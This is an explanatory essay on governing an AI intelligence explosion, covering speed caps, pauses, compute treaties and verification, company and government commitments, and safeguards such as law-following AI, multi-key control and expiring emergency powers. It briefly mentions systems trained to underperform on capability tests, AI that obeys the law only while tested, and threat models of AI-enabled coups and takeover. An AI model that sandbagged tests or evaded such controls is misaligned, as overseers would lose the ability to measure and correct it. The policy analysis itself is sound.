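Suppose a company reports rounds of 90, 81 and 73 days. If each round is 10 per cent shorter than the last, the next will take 66 days, and infinitely many rounds will fit into 900 days. But if the rounds are approaching a minimum of 30 days, with the excess over 30 shrinking by 15 per cent each time, the first three will also take 90, 81 and 73 days, and the next will take 67. A regulator could not tell from these reports which pattern the rounds were following, although only the first can lead to a singularity.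 Such reports are more useful for deciding when to tighten supervision than for predicting where growth will end.

Companies may also misjudge or understate their progress, so the September paper suggests that governments could place independent auditors inside them or require outside evaluations before a company uses a new system internally. American nuclear regulators already station inspectors at power plants. METR's study of Anthropic gives some idea of how this might work for AI, but Anthropic could remove information from the published report. A public inspector would need the right to pass such information to the government. The strictest rules would apply to companies with the most advanced research systems, so a small firm using AI to write its software would be exempt.

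### Limiting speed

A government could forbid capability from rising by more than a set percentage in a given period, and it wouldn't need to know r to set this limit. Unlike a one-time cut in research, the limit would change the shape of the growth curve. Take the earlier hyperbola with p = 1.5, which becomes infinite after four years, and suppose a law forbids capability from doubling more than once every six months. Growth reaches the limit after about two years and seven months and is exponential from then on. By year four, capability has risen 57-fold.

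A law limiting how fast AI capability grows would have to name a test and a scale for measuring it. Companies could get around the limit by training their systems to do badly on the test or by improving abilities it leaves out. The limit would also have to apply to an average over time, because a model trained for three months may bring three months' progress on a single day.

Enforced pauses are simpler to check. A pause that recurs at every step sets, in Ord's terms, a minimum generation time. If developers had to stop for three months after each doubling, capability could double at most four times a year, a 16-fold increase, however good the AI researchers became. A single pause at one capability level would only delay the later doublings. Research has to stop during either kind of pause, or developers will store up improvements and release them together.

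A pause could also last until the company met a condition, such as showing that it could monitor its automated research reliably. The September paper suggests such conditions and adds that other affected groups could have a say in whether development continues. A condition like this makes the length of the pause depend on safety, but it gives whoever judges the evidence great power over the company.

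### Limiting computing power

Regulators can count chips more easily than they can measure an AI system's abilities. The September paper proposes closer oversight of data centres that run automated research, with procedures for pausing particular research jobs in an emergency. Some systems might have to run on networks with no outside connection. Inspectors would still have to distinguish research from other work, which could be hard because an AI system improving a training method may use the same chips in much the same way as one writing software for a customer.

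International limits also require each country to know that the others are complying. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, contains a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training runs of more than 10^24 operations, roughly a twentieth of the estimated total for GPT-4. Clusters with more computing power than 16 of NVIDIA's H100 chips would have to be in monitored facilities. At a typical rate of use, 16 of these chips would need about five years to perform 10^24 operations, so a group could not easily break the ban with a cluster small enough to go unmonitored.

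Better algorithms would weaken the ban, as they would any fixed threshold. If algorithms kept improving at the recent rate that the September paper uses, in three years a run at the limit would achieve what now takes 256 times as much computation. The draft treaty therefore also prohibits research that leads towards superintelligence. This prohibition would be much harder to enforce, because two people can develop an algorithm in a private conversation.

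Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying international agreements on AI*, describe six largely independent ways to check compliance, including security features built into chips, monitoring devices attached to them, and protection for whistleblowers. With several methods in use, none needs to be very reliable. If each independently had a 30 per cent chance of catching a violation, the chance that at least one would catch it would be 88 per cent. But the devices and inspection teams do not exist on the necessary scale, and states would have to prepare them before relying on a treaty.

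### Promises and duties

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for independent evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for others, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, the news agency ANI reported. HotNews.ro's *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă* also reports that both companies have accepted independent evaluators. Neither promise limits how fast the companies may improve their models.

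President Trump and six technology companies then signed a White House accord on 29 September. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. A few days earlier, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States had announced a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue with China, Axios reported. The September paper recommends sharing information about incidents as one way to reduce the risk of war.

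| Measure | Legal status | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI | Company promise | Outside examination of models |
| White House accord | Voluntary, not enforceable in court | Internal controls and an external auditor |
| US–China dialogue | Agreement to talk | Exchanges and an incident channel |
| California's SB 53 | Law in force since January 2026 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports, summaries of risks from internal use |
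| EU AI Act | Duties for general-purpose models since August 2025 | Risk assessment and incident reports for the most powerful models |
| New York's RAISE Act | Law that takes effect in January 2027 | Safety plans and incident reports |

None of the three laws limits the pace of research. According to Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, the EU AI Act and a White House security memorandum both treat AI that builds AI as a key concern. But this does not oblige companies to slow down. The September paper finds that current mandatory reporting rules either cover internal research inadequately or fail to specify which indicators companies must report. A company could therefore obey them without telling any government what share of its research is done by AI.

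### Would slowing down help?

Noah Smith, who writes Noahpinion, doubts that slowing AI would accomplish much. He argues that if progress ran at half speed, an intelligence explosion due in 2028 might come in 2030, and one due in 2032 might come in 2037, but safety research would fall behind in either case. He thinks only a complete halt would prevent the explosion, and he does not believe anyone could organise one, although he thinks a slowdown is possible if people become frightened enough.

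Smith is right that a uniform slowdown would postpone a singularity without preventing it. He does not consider a cap on the growth rate or a pause at every step, either of which would prevent one for as long as states enforced it. A two-year delay would also matter to a legislature that needs 18 months to pass a law. His objection about rivals, which he takes from Vinge, is harder to answer, because a cap in one country would give its competitors time to catch up. Such a cap would have to be temporary or part of an agreement that the parties could verify.

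He also questions whether an explosion would be much more dangerous than the progress already under way. He expects AI to surpass people in most fields within a fairly small number of years even at the present steady pace. The economic effects could still be sudden, because firms tend to adopt a technology once it becomes useful enough, and each industry then gains quickly, a pattern he supports with research on electrification. His point weakens the case for rules that apply only after someone proves an explosion is happening. It supports limiting the speed of progress whatever the cause, though even slow growth can carry a system past the level at which it suddenly becomes useful to attackers.

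### Favoured companies and delayed benefits

Limits could protect the companies that are already ahead. According to the September paper, a government might use badly designed powers to slow every company except a favoured one. Licences for computing power are especially risky because they could lock in the present distribution of chips. By contrast, a speed limit at the frontier binds the leader first and lets followers narrow the gap, provided the rules for smaller companies are light enough for them to continue.

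Delay also has drawbacks. Dean Ball, who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional, argues that the abilities people fear are also the ones they want. A system that could help design a dangerous chemical might also find new materials, and medical progress depends on the same biology skills that a terrorist could misuse. AI companies also rely on AI to watch their agents, protect their networks and study how models work, so a ban on using AI to improve AI could make the systems less safe. Ball compares the fear of recursive self-improvement with the climate movement, which in his view turned from opposing carbon emissions to opposing energy use in general.

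Governments could limit research on AI without limiting the use of AI in other fields. The September paper suggests tax incentives, prizes and reserved computing power for work such as finding treatments for neglected diseases. A government could then slow the improvement loop while hospitals and laboratories got more from existing models. But better models would arrive later, and patients who needed a discovery that only a better model could make would have to wait longer for it.

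Ball also thinks the debate confuses weak recursion, in which AI helps people do research, with strong recursion, in which AI runs the research itself. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* describes a similar split among observers, some seeing the start of Good's feedback loop and others something closer to the switch from paper to spreadsheets. Ball would outlaw giving AI control over the development of its successors, but not using it as a tool. He also supports placing evaluators inside the largest companies, conducting audits, and publishing worrying incidents even when they caused no harm.

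Ball and the September paper therefore agree on most of the proposals about information, but they differ over speed. A law requiring real human control over goals would meet Ball's main concern. It would not by itself keep speed low, so a government worried about having too little time would need a separate limit on speed.

### Changing the economy

All these proposals leave in place the competition that makes companies want to go faster. Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, argues that this competition is the real danger. In his thought experiment, engineers have solved the technical problem of making AI pursue its assigned goals, and governments hardly interfere with markets. Firms that keep more of their earnings grow faster and displace the rest. He writes the earnings that all firms together retain as

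RE = F − wL − (i + δ)K − g

where F is output, wL is wages, iK is what firms pay to households that own capital, δK is the wearing out of equipment, and g is net taxes. Competition favours firms that raise F and cut everything subtracted from it. Wages fall to what a worker needs to survive, or to nothing if machines are cheaper. Payments to owners fall to zero as well, because a firm that pays its shareholders loses out to one that has none or belongs to other firms. Automated trading can even take over the owners' job of deciding where to invest.

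The rich would therefore lose along with everyone else, which gives Pueyo hope because they too would have an interest in changing the system. He favours degrowth, a materially smaller economy with more sharing and redistribution. He also disputes that vast growth would make it cheap to support people without jobs. If output grew mainly in online services while land stayed scarce, food prices could rise so much that a tiny share of a huge economy would buy very little.

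*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) proposes caps on resource use, so that gains in efficiency do not simply lead to more production. It also proposes treating AI as a common resource, preferring tools that strengthen people's autonomy to agents that act alone, and having systems aim for a sufficient result instead of the maximum.

Pueyo's conclusion depends heavily on his assumptions of almost unlimited technology and almost no political limits on markets. A state that could still tax firms and enforce shareholders' rights would stop the process well before wages and dividends reached zero. His argument is more convincing as an account of why voluntary restraint tends to fail, since a company that slows down alone falls behind the others. His remedy, degrowth, faces the same pressure, because a country that shrank its economy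 alone would fall behind its rivals in ordinary industry as well as in AI. Degrowth would therefore need international agreement at least as much as a limit on chips would.

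## Proposals to keep constitutional government through rapid growth

International limits on AI might come too late or never, so some proposals are designed to keep governments bound by law if rapid growth happens anyway. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) starts from Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's idea of the "narrow corridor", which holds that freedom needs a state strong enough to keep order and a society strong enough to resist the state. The corridor lies between the "despotic Leviathan", a state that suppresses its people, and the "absent Leviathan", a state too weak to protect them.

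Officials and private groups both keep trying to gain power, so a country stays in the corridor only if each side keeps up with the other. In the early twentieth century, industrial work made mass movements easier to organise, and democratic states adapted with social insurance and formal collective bargaining.

### Two ways out of the corridor

AI could make the state too strong by making it easy to watch everyone and enforce every rule. Many laws are tolerable only because officers overlook small breaches. Tesla's driving software had learned from human drivers to roll through stop signs at empty junctions, which led to a recall in 2022. With AI monitoring every camera, a state could enforce such rules just as strictly against people. Bullock and colleagues see a possible benefit, since strict enforcement would expose bad laws and create pressure to change them. But that helps only if the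 legislature can change them quickly and people can still complain safely.

The state could become too weak if companies, criminals and campaigners got capable AI before officials did. They could use it to hide money, invent false identities or organise an insurgency. Even an agency with good AI may fail to act on the results. In one trial that Bullock and colleagues cite, a model identified fake firms and inspectors confirmed that they did not exist, but the tax department had no clear procedure for following up. *AI and Leviathan Part III*, published by the Foundation for American Innovation, where Hammond works, treats weakness as the default outcome, with slow governments breaking up or retreating to a few core tasks.

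A country could also leave the corridor on both sides at once, if its government watched citizens closely but could not control the companies that supplied its AI. Remedies for one danger can worsen the other. Bullock, in *Future-Proofing Governance in the Age of AGI*, warns that criminals could outmanoeuvre a government that adopts AI too slowly, while adopting it hastily without safeguards could lead to surveillance.

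### AI that refuses illegal orders

Coups have always needed people who might refuse to take part. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan et al., 2025) proposes keeping that check when machines replace soldiers and officials by designing AI agents to obey human laws. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) adds that agents must obey the law even when told not to, and that governments should verify that they do so before giving them any official power. An AI police system, for example, would have to refuse an illegal order to arrest opposition leaders. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) explains that the agents would have legal duties without the full rights of legal persons.

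It is often unclear whether an order is legal. MacAskill and Moorhouse ask what an AI system should do if it must obey both the US Constitution and the president, and the president gives an order that may be unconstitutional. Refusing at the slightest doubt could paralyse the government, but if the system refuses only when it is certain, a plotter needs only a plausible legal excuse to get it to obey. The system could refer doubtful orders to a court, but some would be too urgent to wait for a hearing.

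A ruler might also change the law first, and a perfectly law-abiding army would then enforce the new law, however oppressive. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that AI might refuse to help with extreme attempts to gain power even when they are legal. That would close this loophole, but whoever wrote the AI's instructions, at present usually a company, would then decide how much power was too much.

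Nobody can yet guarantee that an AI system that obeys the law during tests will still obey it afterwards. O'Keefe and colleagues call their account of law-following AI only a first step. More than forty scholars discussed the idea in August 2025, and the Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) summarises their ideas without claiming that they agreed.

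### Dividing control of armies and agencies

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, who describe how a small group could use AI to seize a state, recommend against centralised control of military AI. One safeguard is to require several officials to approve an order. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, mentions a related mechanism that would let a set number of keyholders, acting together, disable AI chips remotely.

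Suppose five officials hold keys to a military system and any three can activate it. If a plotter has a 20 per cent chance of winning over each official, independently of the others, the chance of getting at least three keys is about 6 per cent. But if all five owe their jobs to the plotter, the extra keys add almost no protection. The keyholders should therefore come from different institutions, such as the legislature, the courts and the armed forces.

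A country under attack may not have time to collect three approvals. It could require three keyholders to start an operation and let any one of them stop it, but then an enemy who stole one key could disarm the country. Bullock and colleagues warn that one model used across many agencies could make the same harmful decision in all of them at once. Buying systems from several suppliers gives some protection against such a shared flaw.

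### Emergency powers that expire

A government could decide before a crisis what would trigger special measures. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest agreeing that an intelligence explosion has begun once AI does, for example, half of the work of machine learning researchers. Without such a trigger, each advance might seem too small to require a decision. They also mention if-then commitments, which are promises to take certain precautions if a specified warning sign appears. These impose little burden if the sign never appears. However, a company could understate AI's share of the work to avoid the measures, or a president could overstate it to gain power, so somebody independent of both would have to measure it.

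Emergency powers usually need an end date. The Roman Republic limited its dictators to six months, until Sulla and then Caesar held the office without that limit. Renewal can become routine. American presidents have renewed the national emergency over Iran every year since President Carter declared it in 1979. In 2004, the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed requiring a larger legislative majority for each renewal. A simple majority could approve emergency powers for two months, but further two-month periods would need 60 per cent, then 70, then 80.

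For example, a legislature of 100 members could use this scheme while AI capability doubles every month. It might let ministers direct data centres and use the best available AI for policing and defence.

| Vote | Votes needed | AI capability (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 51 | 1 |
| Month 2 | 60 | 4 |
| Month 4 | 70 | 16 |
| Month 6 | 80 | 64 |

If 66 members support the government in every vote, the powers are renewed in month 2 and end in month 4. If renewal were yearly, AI would become 4,096 times as capable between votes.

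Ending the powers protects citizens from the government, but it also removes the government's defences when AI is 16 times as capable as it was at the start. To avoid this, the legislature could separate powers that restrain AI companies from powers that strengthen the government. Limits on the companies could continue under an ordinary law, while detention without trial or command of AI police would need the rising majorities. Some powers would be hard to classify, such as taking over a data centre, which both restrains its owner and strengthens ministers.

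Ministers would also gain power between votes, because two months after a vote the AI they command would be four times as capable as the one members approved. The legislature could forbid upgrades until the next vote, but by then the government's system would be only a quarter as capable as the best one outside. With monthly votes it would be half as capable, but members would have little time for scrutiny. In the three weeks inspectors might take to write a report, capability would rise by about 60 per cent.

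An end date also needs enforcement. The system could be designed to stop working unless the legislature renewed its access keys, but ministers might use the first two months to make a copy that needed no keys.

### Who owns the AI companies

Shares in AI companies could give people an income after machines take their jobs. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) warns that if a few owners control advanced AI, their economic power could undermine democratic institutions.

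*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe et al., 2020) proposes that AI companies promise in advance to give away part of any extremely large profits. The expected cost of the promise is low while such profits seem unlikely. Suppose world output is $115 trillion and a company has promised half of any profits above 1 per cent of that. If its profits reached 3 per cent of world output, it would owe $1.15 trillion a year, or about $140 for every person alive. But a fast-growing company might spend all its earnings on more data centres and report little profit. It might also become powerful enough to ignore a court that ordered it to pay.

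Bostrom proposes an open global investment model, in which one or more companies develop advanced AI under government rules and sell shares to investors worldwide, including foreign governments. The host state promises not to nationalise the companies, impose special punitive taxes or force foreigners to sell. Some data centres would be abroad, where other governments could seize them as a last resort if the host broke its promises. Bostrom thinks property rights may prove more reliable than new institutions, because powerful people in many countries would lose money if property rights collapsed.

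Bostrom also argues that the model is fairer than an American national project. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. A project owned equally by all Americans would have a worldwide coefficient of about 0.96, since they make up 4.2 per cent of humanity. He estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for global share ownership. Within the United States the comparison reverses, because equal public ownership would give a coefficient of zero, while the richest 1 per cent of Americans own 54 per cent of publicly traded shares.

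A company can have many owners and still be controlled by a few of them. Bostrom's example includes shares with one vote each and founder shares with 1,000 votes each. If founder shares made up 1 per cent of the total and all other shares had one vote each, the founders would hold 91 per cent of the votes. Bostrom says his numbers are only illustrations and that voting rights should ideally be spread widely as well. Harvard's Ash Center (2024) had already objected that a company's board cannot adequately represent the public, however well-intentioned its rules.

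The promise not to nationalise would also remove a government's last resort against a company that had outgrown the state. The government could still regulate the company and halt dangerous work, as long as it could enforce its orders. Bostrom considers today's arrangement an imperfect version of his model, which he proposes without great conviction.

### AI for parliaments and courts

In 2023, the American government began an inventory of its uses of AI and counted more than 1,000. Most analysed data or helped officials make decisions. MacAskill and Moorhouse noted in 2025 that civil servants doing sensitive work in the United States and Britain could not easily use the best models available to the public. They want governments to arrange secure access to these models and train staff before a crisis.

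If only ministries get better AI tools, the executive gains power relative to the institutions that supervise it. A legislature could use its own AI to check ministers' claims and forecast the effects of bills, choosing systems with a public record of accurate forecasts.

Courts would also need help. Suppose an agency makes 100,000 decisions a year, people appeal against 1 per cent of them, and the court can hear 1,000 cases a year. If AI lets the agency make a million decisions a year and the appeal rate stays the same, the court will receive 10,000 appeals a year, and its backlog will grow by 9,000 cases, or nine years' work, every year. AI could find precedents and group similar cases while judges kept the final decision. But if the court used the same model as the agency, it might miss the agency's mistakes.

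Courts could also use AI to find out whom an agency targets. Bullock and colleagues describe an American tax system that audited many low-income families partly because their returns were simple enough for basic software to check. Better AI could examine the complicated returns of the rich too, but only if officials chose to use it that way.

Another idea is "digital twins", AI models of individual citizens that could express their views when the citizens lack the time. Even if the twins were right 99 per cent of the time, their errors could move up to a million votes in an election with 100 million voters, if those errors all favoured the same side. People might also lose the habit of taking part in politics themselves.

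### Postponing what cannot be undone

MacAskill and Moorhouse would postpone some decisions about space. Russia increased its territory fiftyfold between the mid-1500s and 1900, partly through better weapons, and still benefits from the land it gained. The first country to mine asteroids or settle other star systems might keep its advantage for far longer. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest temporary restrictions on claiming resources in space, which could be delayed until an intelligence explosion was under way or the space economy had reached 1 per cent of the size of Earth's. Missions beyond the solar system would need broad international consent.

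Votes for AI systems would be even harder to take back. If every copy had one vote, and each copy made another every day, the descendants of a single system would outnumber 100 million human voters within 27 days. They could then block any attempt to repeal the law that gave them the vote.

But postponing a decision also favours some parties over others. A ban on space mining helps countries with few rockets and holds back the leader. Delaying legal protection for AI systems benefits their owners, and harms the systems if they can suffer. Delaying a decision about who should own AI wealth leaves it with the present owners, who may become harder to tax as they grow richer. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore want early action against concentrated power. A legislature can reasonably wait if every option will still be open later, but not if waiting gives one side the power to decide alone. It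 should also specify who can end the delay, or a small group with a veto could make it permanent.

### One project or several

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* notes that if one project gained a decisive strategic advantage, it alone would choose whether to give power back. The number of projects and who supervises them could therefore matter more than most ordinary constitutional rules.

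Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* tentatively favours a single project run by a group of countries. The table compares this option with two alternatives.

| Alternative | Advantages of the international project | Disadvantages of the international project |
|---|---|---|
| Regulated private companies | Less racing, more time to manage risks, perhaps better security | More concentrated power, less innovation |
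| A project led by the United Nations | More feasible, fewer concessions to authoritarian states, less risk of deadlock in the Security Council | Less legitimate, less likely to include China |

The author worries that such an unusual arrangement could be bureaucratic and make bad decisions. *Towards a Global Agency for Governing Artificial General Intelligence* (Bullock, 2025) goes further and considers a single global agency that would control advanced AI, though Bullock expects immense obstacles. A project run by one country would be simpler to set up, but citizens of other countries would have no vote over it. Bostrom takes no position on whether one company or several would be better.

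Competing projects could check one another, but they also give more people a chance to seize power. Suppose each project's leaders have a 5 per cent chance of attempting a takeover, and an attempt succeeds unless another project stops it. The risk of a successful takeover is 5 per cent with one project, while five independent projects have about a 23 per cent chance of at least one attempt. If the other projects stop nine attempts in ten, the risk of a successful takeover falls to about 2 per cent, but if they stop only half, it is about 12 per cent. Five projects are safer than one only if they can stop nearly four attempts in five, which becomes less likely as the leading project pulls further ahead.
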